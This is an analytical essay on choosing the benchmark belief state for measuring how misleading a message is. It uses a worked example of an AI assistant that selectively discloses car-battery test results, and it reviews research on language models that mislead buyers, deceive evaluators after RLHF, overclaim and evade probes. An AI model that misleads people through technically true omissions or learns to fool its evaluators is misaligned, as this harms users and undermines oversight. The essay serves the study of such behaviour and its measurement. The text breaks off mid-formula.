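# Choosing the benchmark belief state for measuring how far a message misleads

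## What is measured, and the two choices behind every measure

A message misleads when it leaves its receiver with worse beliefs, even if nothing in it is false. An advertisement can list a product's strengths and leave out its faults. A witness can truthfully answer a slightly different question from the one the lawyer asked. Philosophers, economists and consumer regulators have long tried to say when this amounts to deception, and AI researchers now try to measure how often language models do it. To measure the effect itself, one has to look beyond the wording and compare the receiver's beliefs with a benchmark. Most of the disagreement is over what that benchmark should be.

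Suppose a buyer asks an AI assistant whether a used car's battery will last three more years. The assistant has the car's test file. It truthfully replies that the battery held its charge overnight and kept a normal voltage under load, but it leaves out a capacity reading far below that of a new battery and a failed start in January. This is selective disclosure, which means stating some relevant truths while leaving out others. The assistant is the sender and the buyer is the receiver.

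A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The buyer's credence that the battery will last three more years is 0.5 before the assistant's answer (the prior) and 0.7 after it (the posterior). By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a move from even odds to odds of seven to three means that the buyer took the reported results to be about 2.3 times as likely from a battery that will last as from one that will not. A buyer who suspected the assistant of holding back bad results would have raised their credence less, or even lowered it. How far a message misleads therefore depends on more than its words. The economist Joel Sobel makes the same point about sales talk in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019). If buyers fully expect a seller's inflated claims and discount them, the claims are lies but they deceive nobody.

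The assistant has read the bad results, and its own credence is 0.3. If it had told the buyer this, the buyer would have trusted it and also ended at 0.3. That reply would have been the candid answer, which is what a sender would say if it aimed only to convey what it believes on the question and how sure it is. But the assistant has misread the file. The mechanic took the low capacity reading on a freezing morning, when batteries deliver less than usual, and a loose cable caused the failed start. Sound reasoning from everything in the file gives 0.8, the full-information posterior.

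A buyer who assigns a probability of 0.7 to the battery lasting does not outright believe that it will last, so a definition of deception that requires an outright false belief would miss the case. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, reject that requirement as too narrow. In their poker example, a big bet may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it may create enough doubt to make him fold. On their account, a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate, and it deceives if the sender also benefits from misleading the receiver. Other philosophers require intent instead of benefit. A measure of beliefs needs only the term "misleading", which requires neither.

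People readily give answers like the assistant's. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) asked 550 online participants to imagine selling a car. It had twice failed to start in the past year but had started without trouble the week before, at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. A buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems. Some participants chose between the truth and a reply about the smooth drive and the cold start, and 71% of them sent the misleading reply. Others chose between the truth and a flat denial, and 55% of them sent the denial, although the denial had the better chance of a sale (80% against 60%). One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, was later accused of fabricating data in other papers. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators record who handled the data, three of the other four say she took no part in collecting the data for this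 experiment, and the fourth does not know.

Language models also mislead. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the seller of a used car with two minor collisions on its record. Asked about accidents, it mentioned "a couple of very minor cosmetic bumps" and then praised the new paint. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models on haggling over groceries and household goods. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also judged honesty, with access to the whole conversation and both sides' true price limits. It scored outright lies 0, misleading but technically true statements 1, and fully helpful ones 4. When only one side knew both price limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, whichever model played it.

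### A target and a comparison point

Scoring the battery answer takes a distance between beliefs. Squared error is the squared gap between a credence and whatever it ought to match. If the battery does last, the right credence is 1, and the buyer's 0.7 has an error of 0.3², or 0.09. That figure alone does not tell whether the answer did any harm, because the buyer's earlier credence of 0.5 had an error of 0.25. One has to subtract:

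misleading = (*q* − *T*)² − (*c* − *T*)²

*q* is the receiver's credence after the message. *T* is the target, the belief state from which one measures distance. The comparison point, *c*, is the receiver's credence under the alternative that counts as "not misled". A positive score means that the message left the receiver further from the target than the alternative would have, and a negative score means that it left the receiver nearer.

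The formula is a way of ordering the proposals, and their authors do not share it as a definition. Five candidates for the benchmark recur. The truth, the sender's own credence and the full-information posterior serve as targets, while the receiver's prior and the beliefs that a candid answer would have produced serve as comparison points. Someone who argues for the truth as the benchmark may therefore not disagree with someone who argues for the prior.

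Researchers have used all three targets. The rule that classed Gemini's remark about the bumps as misleading checked it against a record of the facts. The buyer in that test was a script, so there were no beliefs to measure. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, come closest to the formula. They use the true facts as the target and the listener's earlier beliefs as the comparison point, but they measure absolute distance instead of squared distance. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, relate a model's claims to the probability the model assigns to them, so their target is the sender's credence. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, compares the interpretation a message encourages with the one the evidence warrants.

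Theorists also differ on the comparison point. The philosopher Brian Skyrms looks at whether a signal moves probabilities in the wrong direction from where they stood before it. Sobel looks at whether another message available to the sender would have left the receiver closer to the truth.

### The battery answer, scored

With the buyer at 0.7 after the answer, the formula gives these scores:

| Target | Compared with the prior (0.5) | Compared with a candid answer (0.3) |
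|---|---|---|
| Truth, if the battery lasts (1) | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| Truth, if the battery fails (0) | +0.24 | +0.40 |
| Sender's credence (0.3) | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Full-information posterior (0.8) | −0.08 | −0.24 |

So the same true sentences, spoken to the same buyer, are misleading or helpful depending on the benchmark. The answer pushed the buyer the wrong way if the benchmark is what the assistant believed, but the right way if it is what the file supports. The push in the right direction was luck, because the assistant left out bad results that it wrongly thought were informative.

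Factoring the formula into (*q* − *c*)(*q* + *c* − 2*T*) shows what determines the score's sign. When the message leaves the receiver's credence above the comparison point, as it does in both columns, the score is positive exactly when the target is below the midpoint between that credence and the comparison point. The midpoint is 0.6 for the prior and 0.5 for the candid answer. The two columns agree in sign because the assistant's 0.3 is below both midpoints and the file's 0.8 is above both. If the file had supported 0.55, the signs would have differed, with the answer scoring +0.02 against the prior and −0.04 against the candid answer.

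Because *T* appears only once and unsquared in the factored form, the score for an intermediate target is a weighted average of the scores for the two possible outcomes. With the assistant's credence as the weights, 0.3 for lasting and 0.7 for failing, the result is 0.3 × (−0.16) + 0.7 × 0.24 = +0.12, the figure in the table. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give −0.08. Using the sender's credence as the target therefore scores a message by the harm or good the sender itself should expect from it, while using the full-information posterior gives the expectation of someone who had read the file properly. Under squared error, choosing a target means deciding whether to wait for the outcome and, if not, whose probabilities to use in the meantime. This does not hold for absolute distance. With the assistant's credence as the target and the prior as the baseline, the weighted average is 0.08 but the direct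 score is 0.20.

One claim and squared error are enough for every worked example, but both are also choices. Most messages bear on many claims at once, and Fallis and Lewis note that formal epistemologists have not settled between squared error and a logarithmic rule. Using a single claim makes beliefs easier to compare because all credences lie on one line, and Sobel points out that one of any two different beliefs is then always closer to the truth. With three or more possibilities, different measures of closeness can rank beliefs differently. In the battery case, the logarithmic rule would change the sizes of the scores but not their signs.

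### Why the choice of target stayed out of sight

Economists and philosophers studied misleading signals for decades without having to choose a target, because their models made the three targets identical. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set the pattern in economics. In its model, a "better-informed Sender" sends a signal about its private information to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both do. Philosophers start from a similar game, in which the sender observes the true state of the world before speaking. Fallis and Lewis point out in a footnote that, for such a sender, the probability of each possible state is either zero or one. The sender's credence therefore matches the truth, and so does the full-information posterior, because no further evidence could improve on that credence. If the assistant had known for certain that the battery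 would fail, all three targets would have been 0, and its answer would have scored +0.24 against the prior on each of them.

Sobel's definitions merge two standards of accuracy. He describes a receiver's beliefs as accurate "if they reflect the Sender's information", but his formal condition requires the receiver to put probability 1 on the true state. In discussing lies, he notes that the sender's beliefs and objective truth differ only if the sender may hold statistically inaccurate beliefs, and that anyone enforcing a law against lying would want the objective standard. Assuming a fully informed sender does not settle the comparison point, because the receiver still believed something beforehand and could have heard something else. Sobel had to choose there, and he gave reasons for preferring another available message to the prior.

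Later economists relaxed the assumption. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed the 1982 model so that the sender must first acquire its information. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, give the sender only a noisy signal, the true state plus a random error, and penalize it for deception in proportion to the squared gap between the receiver's expectation and its own. Suppose the state varies around zero and the error varies just as much. A sender who sees a signal of 2 should then expect the state to be 1. If the state is really 3, the sender incurs no penalty for a message that leads the receiver to expect 1, which is far too low, but is penalized for a message that leads the receiver to expect 3, which is correct. Bertomeu and Cheynel's target is the sender's expectation. They subtract nothing for a comparison point, which amounts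 to comparing the message with one that would have brought the receiver exactly to that expectation.

Even their sender reasons flawlessly from the signal, though, so its belief still matches what its evidence supports. For the two to differ, a model needs a sender who can misread or overlook some of the evidence, as the battery assistant did. In his extensions, Sobel touches on a related case in which sender and receiver start from different beliefs, and he proposes applying his concepts from the sender's perspective.

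Several tests of AI models still assume that the sender knows the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues let the deceiver observe the state of the world, and the bargaining agents of Miceli-Barone and colleagues know their own price limits for certain. This assumption is wrong for an assistant that advises on batteries, symptoms or investments, since much of what people ask it is uncertain and some of what it believes is false. Liang and colleagues included a shopping condition in which the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature the shopper wanted. Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, asserted that the feature was there in 20.9% of those cases before fine-tuning on human feedback and in 84.5% after it. Liang and colleagues count all of these assertions as deceptive, even though the assertion moved a trusting shopper towards the truth whenever the product did have the feature.

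## The truth as the benchmark

The main reason for measuring from the truth is that people's plans go wrong when their beliefs are false, whatever the sender thought. If the buyer takes the car and the battery dies in its second winter, the tow and the new battery cost the same whether the assistant lied, guessed or misread the mechanic's file.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that tells someone a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal that the user's belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. In all three cases, the user reads the same sentence and forms the same false belief. The paper therefore defines deception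 as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, and leaves aside whether models have beliefs or intentions.

Measuring a message against the truth doesn't require knowing what the sender believes, which is a practical advantage with language models. Wu, Du and colleagues found that models deceive even on ordinary prompts that do nothing to provoke it, so a model's answer to a neutral question is not enough to establish what it believes. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) audit chatbots for Microsoft by comparing their claims with a declared set of reference facts. They count inventing a source and misdescribing a real one under one heading, because it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript which of the two a chatbot did.

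Even when the facts are fixed, however, judges can still reach different verdicts. Fogliato and colleagues had different models judge the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80% of them and Grok 4.3 passed 95%. GPT-5.5, judging its own conversations, had a pass rate within two percentage points of Opus's, but the two models agreed on only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged. Opus more often objected to mild concessions under pressure from the user, and GPT-5.5 to literal factual slips.

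It also matters whether one compares the message's sentences or the recipient's beliefs with the truth. All 50 tests that Shi and colleagues surveyed cover fabrication, 18% cover omission, and only three touch on true statements that mislead by their framing. The battery answer would pass a check of each sentence against the facts, but a check of the buyer's beliefs would catch it if the battery fails.

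### Truth as a limiting case

Skyrms measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared error. For a target distribution *p* and a receiver's distribution *q* over the possible states, it is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

If *p* is certain of the true state, it is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. All the other terms vanish, leaving ln(1/*q*), or −ln *q*, where *q* is now the receiver's probability for the true state. This is the logarithmic inaccuracy score, a standard penalty for forecasts. The buyer who gives the battery a 0.7 probability of lasting scores 0.36 if it lasts and 1.20 if it fails, compared with 0.69 either way at the prior of 0.5. On this measure, a message misleads relative to the prior exactly when it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state.

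The truth is therefore the limit of a series of less certain targets. As the target rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 1, its divergence from the buyer's 0.7 grows from 0.03 to 0.12 to 0.36, without a jump at 1. The order of the two distributions matters, however. The divergence from the receiver to the truth is infinite if the receiver has any doubt, because the receiver then gives some probability to a state whose true probability is zero.

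### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues built the most direct measure of this kind for language models. They call it belief misalignment:

belief misalignment = (‖*φ* − *b*_end‖₁ − ‖*φ* − *b*_start‖₁) / *n*

Here *φ* lists the true values, 1 or 0, of several yes-or-no facts. The listener's beliefs about them are *b*_start before the speaker's first utterance and *b*_end after the last of its *n* utterances. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the beliefs and the true values. In one of the paper's examples, a house is big, quiet and has a backyard, but has no garage or basement. The buyer starts out believing that it has all five features, so two of the buyer's beliefs are wrong. After three honest replies from the seller, all five are correct. The score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. A measure that adds up every change of belief, whatever its direction, gives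 this honest seller 2, close to the top of its usual range.

In the formal model, a naive listener assumes that anything the speaker states about a feature is true with probability 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is small, and updates by Bayes' rule. The listener learns nothing from silence, so if the features are independent, only a false statement can mislead it. The battery answer can mislead despite being true, because a good overnight charge is evidence about the next three years. Abdulhai and colleagues give a similar example, in which a true remark about a house's many bathrooms leads the buyer to expect many bedrooms, but they kept correlated features out of their tasks because human annotators would have found them hard to judge.

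Language models played both parts in four tasks. A seller tries to get a buyer to attend a house showing, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, and a charity worker asks for part of a donor's $2 bonus. In the fourth task, two agents divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. Another model, given the true facts, acted as judge and rated the speaker's utterances. According to the main text, a separate model estimated the listener's beliefs, but according to the appendix, the judge did. If it was the judge, its knowledge of the facts may have influenced its estimates. The prompt specifies "only a single integer", so the measure cannot record a partial shift in belief like the battery buyer's, from 0.5 to 0.7.

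Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues, 15 from each task, for deceptiveness on a five-point scale. Their ratings correlated at 0.788 with belief misalignment, at 0.738 with the measure of belief change alone, and at between 0.584 and 0.672 with the three measures that used only the speaker's utterances. The gap between the top two is small for a sample of 60 dialogues, which gives approximate 95% intervals of 0.67 to 0.87 for the first correlation and 0.60 to 0.84 for the second. Both measures scored the same dialogues, which makes the comparison more precise, but even if they correlated with each other at 0.9, the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that comparing beliefs with the truth adds anything to measuring how far they moved.

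The results from Abdulhai and colleagues' four tasks are no evidence that the truth is a better target than the speaker's own beliefs, because none of the tasks can separate the two. The house seller's prompt lists the true features of the house, the charity worker's prompt contains the facts about the charity, and the bargaining prompt sets what the items are worth to the speaker. Only the nutrition task leaves room for a difference, since its facts concern the real world and a model has its own views about them. In one published dialogue, the task stipulates that cutting out all carbohydrates boosts energy. The nutritionist warns of a short-term loss of energy and says that many people do better on a balanced diet, and Abdulhai and colleagues count this as misleading. The model may well have believed what it said, but nobody measured its beliefs.

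The nutrition dialogue also shows that a measure can avoid inferring what the sender thinks but still depend on inferring what the receiver believes. According to the record, the patient stopped believing in cutting carbohydrates after the nutritionist's first reply, which was about protein. The patient had just said they weren't interested in giving up carbohydrates, so the estimate may reflect a preference rather than a belief. This change accounts for half of the dialogue's score of 0.33. The other half comes from the patient no longer believing that exercise helps, although the nutritionist had truthfully recommended it.

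A similar problem affects a charity dialogue that Abdulhai and colleagues present as a case of deception by omission. The worker never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. But the donor believed that it had at both the start and the end, so the omission adds nothing to a score that subtracts the prior. The dialogue's score of 0.25 comes from two other beliefs that changed at the last measurement. In one case, the donor stopped believing that a community kitchen was planned, although the worker had talked about it in almost every reply.

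### Training against the measure

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a penalty in reinforcement learning. On the house task, a small instruction-tuned Llama model had a misalignment score of 0.49, and the version trained with the penalty had a score of 0.11. The seller's success at the task also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40.

Raw scores on the house task ran from about −1 to 0.5, and Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled them to a range of 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear, a dialogue that left the buyer no better or worse informed would score about 0.67. The ordinary model's score of 0.49 would then mean that its buyers already ended up closer to the truth on average. Training would have made the model more informative, which is different from stopping it from misleading people. The reported reduction of 77.6% also depends on where zero is set on the scale.

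The effects of prompting are harder to explain. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.47 when told to lie to the buyer and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect when asked to be honest but, judging by the published dialogues, errors in the estimated beliefs are at least as likely an explanation.

### Human evaluators and correct answers

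An earlier experiment measured people's beliefs against the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Before and after this training, people judged the answers of two small models, one for questions about long stories and one for programming problems. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 programming students had ten minutes. The models became hardly more accurate, but people approved their answers more often.

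The clearest figures are for wrong answers, which evaluators accepted more often after the model was trained. The acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Wen and colleagues counted only problems that both the old and the new model got wrong, so the comparison point was what evaluators believed after seeing the old model's answer. Evaluators stated their confidence in steps of 25 points, but a squared-error score is ruled out because the payments discouraged them from answering 50% and Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities.

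The study did not test what the models believed. The closest it came was using a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activations for signs of bad behaviour. Earlier researchers had used such a probe to detect a deliberately sabotaged model almost every time. On the models trained by RLHF, it did little better than guessing, so it is unclear whether these models "knew" their answers were wrong.

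Later work suggests that they could not have known on most of the reading questions. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut each story off after a few hundred words. GPT-4o classified some 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from what was left. The reward model, which stood in for human raters during training, was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

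In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that real evaluators have no time to check long documents either. The dispute is about how far the result applies to ordinary training. It doesn't affect the finding that these evaluators accepted more wrong answers, which someone who uses the truth as the benchmark can report without knowing why the models gave those answers.

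### Questions without a settled answer

Both teams could measure from the truth because they chose questions with known answers. Untimed readers had settled the story questions, test cases settled the programs, and the experimenters decided whether the house had a garage. People also ask assistants whether a merger will pay off or what caused a war, and some of those answers become known only years later, if at all. An auditor who wants a score today has to substitute something else for the truth, such as a panel's verdict, and a panel can be wrong in the same direction every time. Ward, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Tall Tales at Different Scales* that models learn to lie when the evaluator who trains them makes systematic mistakes. An auditor who treated that evaluator's judgments as the truth would count those lies as accurate.

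Other questions have a probability for an answer. Sometimes that probability is a fact, such as the share of patients who get a rash from a drug, or the chance that a radium atom will decay within a century, which physics fixes. The target is then the correct figure, whatever happens to one patient or one atom. The chance of rain tomorrow is harder, because a forecaster with an extra radar image might soundly say 90% where a colleague soundly says 70%. Taking either figure as the target means measuring from what some body of evidence supports, which gives up the truth as the benchmark. We can keep the truth as the benchmark by using whether it actually rains as the target, but that makes the measurement depend partly on luck.

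### Luck and averages

Suppose a forecaster with good data gives a 70% chance of rain, a listener's belief in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the day stays dry. The forecast scores +0.24, the same as the battery answer when the battery fails, although the forecaster did nothing wrong and the listener was right to trust the forecast. Luck can also hide bluffing. A model that guesses between two answers without having seen the end of a story will be right about half the time, and an evaluator who believes a lucky guess moves closer to the truth. Wen and colleagues' acceptance rates for wrong answers exclude these lucky guesses.

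The usual reply is to judge many messages together. If it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, the forecaster scores −0.16 on the rainy days and +0.24 on the dry ones, an average of −0.04. The negative average correctly reflects that the forecasts help on the whole. But it lies two standard errors below zero only after about 84 such forecasts, or about 1,600 for forecasts of 55%. Even then, the average measures the forecaster's practice and doesn't help a person who wants to know whether one particular answer misled them.

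The reply also depends on the distance measure. It works for squared error and the logarithmic score because both are best on average when the listener's credence matches the true frequency. Absolute distance lacks this property. On days when rain has a 70% chance, bringing the listener to 0.7 scores an average of −0.08 under absolute distance, while convincing them that rain is certain scores −0.20, so exaggeration counts as more helpful than an accurate forecast. Under squared error, the same exaggeration scores +0.05 and counts as misleading. Belief misalignment uses absolute distance, which is harmless when the facts are settled and the speaker knows them. Used as a training signal on uncertain questions, it would reward overclaiming.

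Averaging cancels out lucky and unlucky outcomes, but not an honest error that always points the same way. Suppose the assistant misreads every battery file that contains a cold-morning test, and honestly tells each buyer that the battery has a 0.3 chance of lasting when 80% of these batteries will last. Buyers who trust it move from 0.5 to 0.3, and the average score settles at +0.16 however many cars are sold. An assistant that knew the right figure and lied by saying 0.3 would have the same average. Someone who measures from the truth can accept this, since both sets of buyers are equally worse off, but the score doesn't show whether to fix the assistant's reading of test files or its honesty.

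## The sender's own beliefs as the benchmark

When the benchmark is the sender's own belief, the assistant that honestly misreads battery files no longer gets the same score as the one that lies. Both lower the buyer's credence from 0.5 to 0.3. The honest assistant's credence is 0.3, so it scores (0.3 − 0.3)² − (0.5 − 0.3)², or −0.04. The liar's credence is 0.8, so it scores (0.3 − 0.8)² − (0.5 − 0.8)², or +0.16. Only the liar's score is positive, so a developer can tell which assistant is dishonest.

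The main argument for this target is that a sender can honestly convey only what it believes. To bring the buyer to 0.8, the honest assistant would have to say something it considers badly wrong, and a rule that rewarded this would reward an attempted deception that happened to turn out well. We can fairly ask the assistant to report its view of the battery and how sure it is. We can also ask it to read files more carefully, but that is a demand on how it forms its beliefs, which it cannot meet by changing what it tells the buyer.

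People's judgments about lying also follow the speaker's beliefs. Sobel describes an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories people most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false. Philosophers mostly agree, and Benton's *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge* treats it as orthodoxy that someone can lie by saying something true that they believe is false. This evidence is about lies, and the battery answer contains no lie, but it would be odd to judge false statements by what the speaker believed and misleading true ones by something else.

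Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, extends the idea to degrees of belief. He defines "epistemic damage" as how much less accurate a listener's beliefs become from trusting a speaker, and "expected epistemic damage" as how much less accurate the speaker expects them to become. A liar who unwittingly tells the truth does no damage but expects to do some. Krauss ties blame to the expected damage, because it reflects the risk that the speaker knowingly imposes. The honest assistant, by contrast, does damage but expects none. The truth can therefore be the right benchmark for measuring harm, and the sender's beliefs the right benchmark for measuring fault.

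### Expected error

Under squared error, the two measures are closely linked. Let *p* be the sender's credence and *q* the receiver's. The sender thinks that the claim is true with probability *p*, in which case the receiver's error is (1 − *q*)², and false with probability 1 − *p*, in which case it is *q*². The error that the sender expects is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

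Multiplying out the left side gives *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², and adding and subtracting *p*² turns this into the right side. The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on the receiver. It is the error the sender expects of its own credence, so no message could be expected to remove it, and subtracting the comparison point cancels it.

For the battery answer, *p* is 0.3 and the constant is 0.21. The assistant should expect the buyer's error to rise from 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25 before the answer to 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 after it. The increase of 0.12 is the weighted average of the answer's two scores against the truth.

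Using the sender's expectations as the benchmark instead of the outcome removes luck from the score. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain, and moves a listener's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.7, scores −0.04 immediately and keeps that score even if the day stays dry.

The link also holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with *p*, *q* and *c* now standing for whole distributions over the possible states. A message misleads relative to the receiver's earlier beliefs *c* if

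*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) > *D*(*p* ‖ *c*)

A sender who is unsure what the receiver believes takes the expected value of each side. Written out, both sides contain the term Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, and removing it leaves

−Σ *pᵢ* ln *qᵢ* > −Σ *pᵢ* ln *cᵢ*

The quantity −ln *qᵢ* is the receiver's surprise on learning that state *i* is the true one. By this standard, a message therefore misleads if the sender should expect it to leave the receiver more surprised by the truth. The battery answer raises both the divergence (from 0.08 to 0.34) and the expected surprise (from 0.69 to 0.95) by 0.26. The definition applies to any system that has some model of the world and of how its audience will react.

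Krauss reaches the same conclusion by assuming that rational people are "immodest", meaning that they expect their own credences to be more accurate than any others they could adopt. He says his only other assumption is that a credence becomes more accurate as it approaches the truth. However, immodesty is a stronger assumption than it appears, because it also rules out measuring inaccuracy by absolute distance, which satisfies that condition but favours exaggeration.

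### When the receiver knows more than the sender

Krauss infers that a speaker will regard anyone whose credence moves away from the speaker's own as having become less accurate. The inference holds for the car buyer, who knows nothing about the battery beyond what the assistant says and ends with a credence of 0.7 whether or not the battery will last. It fails if the receiver can draw conclusions that the sender cannot.

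Suppose a patient with strange heart symptoms describes them honestly to a cardiologist. The patient thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a certain condition, and so does the doctor before hearing the symptoms. The patient doesn't know what the symptoms mean but expects the doctor to know. If the condition is present, the doctor will go to 0.9, and if it is absent, to 0.05. (A doctor whose credence separated the two cases this reliably could afford to be even surer, but the simple figures make the point.)

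The patient expects the squared distance between the doctor's credence and the patient's to rise from 0 to 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.15², or about 0.116. By that measure, the honest description is misleading. But the patient also expects the doctor's squared error to fall from 0.16 to 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 0.004, which makes the description very helpful.

The two measures come apart because the derivation treated *q* as a fixed number. If *q* varies with the truth, the expected error has a third term:

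expected error = expected (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) − 2 Cov(*q*, truth)

The covariance measures how much higher the sender expects the receiver's credence to be when the claim is true than when it is false. For the car buyer it is zero. For the cardiologist it is 0.136, so the expected error is 0.116 + 0.16 − 0.272 = 0.004.

An AI assistant is often in the patient's position. If it sends the whole battery file to a mechanic, it may well expect the mechanic to reach a different and better conclusion than its own. This benchmark is therefore better stated as a penalty on the error the assistant expects in the recipient's belief than as a penalty on that belief's distance from the assistant's credence. Penalizing distance would discourage the assistant from showing raw results to the people best able to read them.

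It does allow an excuse. A seller who leaves out the failed start could say that he expected the buyer to have the battery tested. But if the buyer would have had it tested anyway, the test lowers the expected error both with and without the seller's message, so that reduction doesn't count in the message's favor. The excuse works only if the message prompted the test.

### Flat statements from unsure senders

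People often sound more certain than they are. Sobel considers a sender who learns only that the state is 2 or 3 and reports that it is 3. He would call this a lie if the state is 2, but he accepts that one could also judge the report by what the sender had observed. Suppose the sender and the receiver both consider 2 and 3 equally likely, and the receiver fully believes the report. Measured from the truth, the report scores −0.25 if the state is 3 and +0.75 if it is 2. Measured from the sender's credence, it scores +0.25 in either state, which seems right because the sender was bluffing in both cases.

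An unsure sender can make a flat statement without bluffing. Sobel notes that if the language has no words for probabilities, both sides may be better off when the sender asserts something it believes is only very likely. A sender with a credence of 0.9 who moves a trusting receiver from 0.5 to 1 scores −0.15, almost as good as the −0.16 for conveying 0.9 exactly. With a credence of 0.6, the sender would score +0.15 for the same statement. The score changes sign at a credence of 0.75, so an unhedged answer from a sender with a lower credence misleads an undecided, fully trusting receiver. Sobel's justification applies less to language models, because they can express probabilities in words.

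Sobel is less sure what to say about probabilistic statements. If a weather forecaster has expert information that puts the chance of rain at 95% and announces 5%, Sobel would want to call the announcement a lie, but an observer may be unable to document what the forecaster knew. If the announcement moves a listener's credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.05, it scores +0.61 by the forecaster's credence. An observer needs to know the forecaster's credence to calculate this score, and finding out a language model's credence requires separate methods.

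Krauss bases a theory of lying on cases like this one. A speaker with a credence of 0.51 in a claim asserts it to a listener with a credence of 0.5. The listener assumes that the speaker is much surer than that and moves to 0.8. Lying is usually defined as requiring the speaker to believe the statement false, so this assertion is not a lie, because the speaker believes the claim, if only just. Yet the speaker should expect to have made the listener's belief less accurate, by about 0.08 under squared error. Krauss would replace the usual condition with a "worse-off requirement", under which the speaker must expect the listener to become less accurate if the listener trusts the statement. Because the requirement is conditional on trust, speakers cannot avoid the charge of lying by pointing out that they expected nobody to believe them.

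Benton (2018) objects in a short reply, *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, that the requirement gives the wrong answer in simple cases. Suppose Ann is certain that a claim is true, knows that Bob is certain it is false, and tells him it is false. She is plainly lying, but she cannot make Bob any less accurate. If Bob's credence in the claim had been 0.1 instead of 0, the same lie would have met the requirement. Benton thinks it absurd that such a small difference in Bob's credence should decide whether Ann lied. He also describes a speaker who has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and asserts it to a listener with the same credence. The listener becomes slightly surer, so the speaker expects the assertion to make the listener less accurate. If the expected loss of accuracy is as large as when Ann lies to Bob at 0.1, Krauss must blame both speakers equally, although one of them was trying to tell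 the truth.

These objections are strong against a definition of lying but weaker against a measure of misleading. The lie to a listener who is already certain scores zero because Krauss compares the listener with their own earlier beliefs, so the problem is the comparison point, not the target. The listener who moves from 0.8 to 0.9 does end up surer than the speaker thinks is warranted, but the score for that is only +0.01. For Ann's lie to do as little damage, it would have to lower Bob's credence by just over half a percentage point. Equal damage therefore involves very different changes in the listeners' credences, so it is less strange than it sounds that the two speakers get the same score.

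In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker considers more likely false than true, whatever its effect on the listener. He holds that lying as such is wrong because it breaks a norm of sincerity, and that the breach is worse the surer the speaker is that the assertion is false. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and for that further wrong Marsili thinks Krauss's measure is roughly right, although Benton's cases show that it needs refining.

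The division also handles an example that a referee put to Krauss. A speaker has a credence of 0.6 in a claim, and the listener has a credence of 0.9. The speaker says the claim is false, knowing that this will lower the listener's credence only to about 0.6. The statement is insincere, but it scores −0.09 because it leaves the listener with almost exactly the speaker's view. A developer who wants an AI system never to do this needs a rule about sincerity as well as a measure of misleading.

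### Penalties for lying and for deceiving

Bertomeu and Cheynel ask what happens when a sender faces both kinds of rule. Their sender wants the receiver to expect a high value of some state *θ*, such as a job candidate's ability. It sees a noisy signal *s* of that state and sends a report *r*, after which the receiver's expectation is *P*(*r*). The sender's payoff is

*P*(*r*) − (*ℓ*/2)(*r* − *s* − *x*)² − (*e*/2)(*P*(*r*) − E[*θ*|*s*])²

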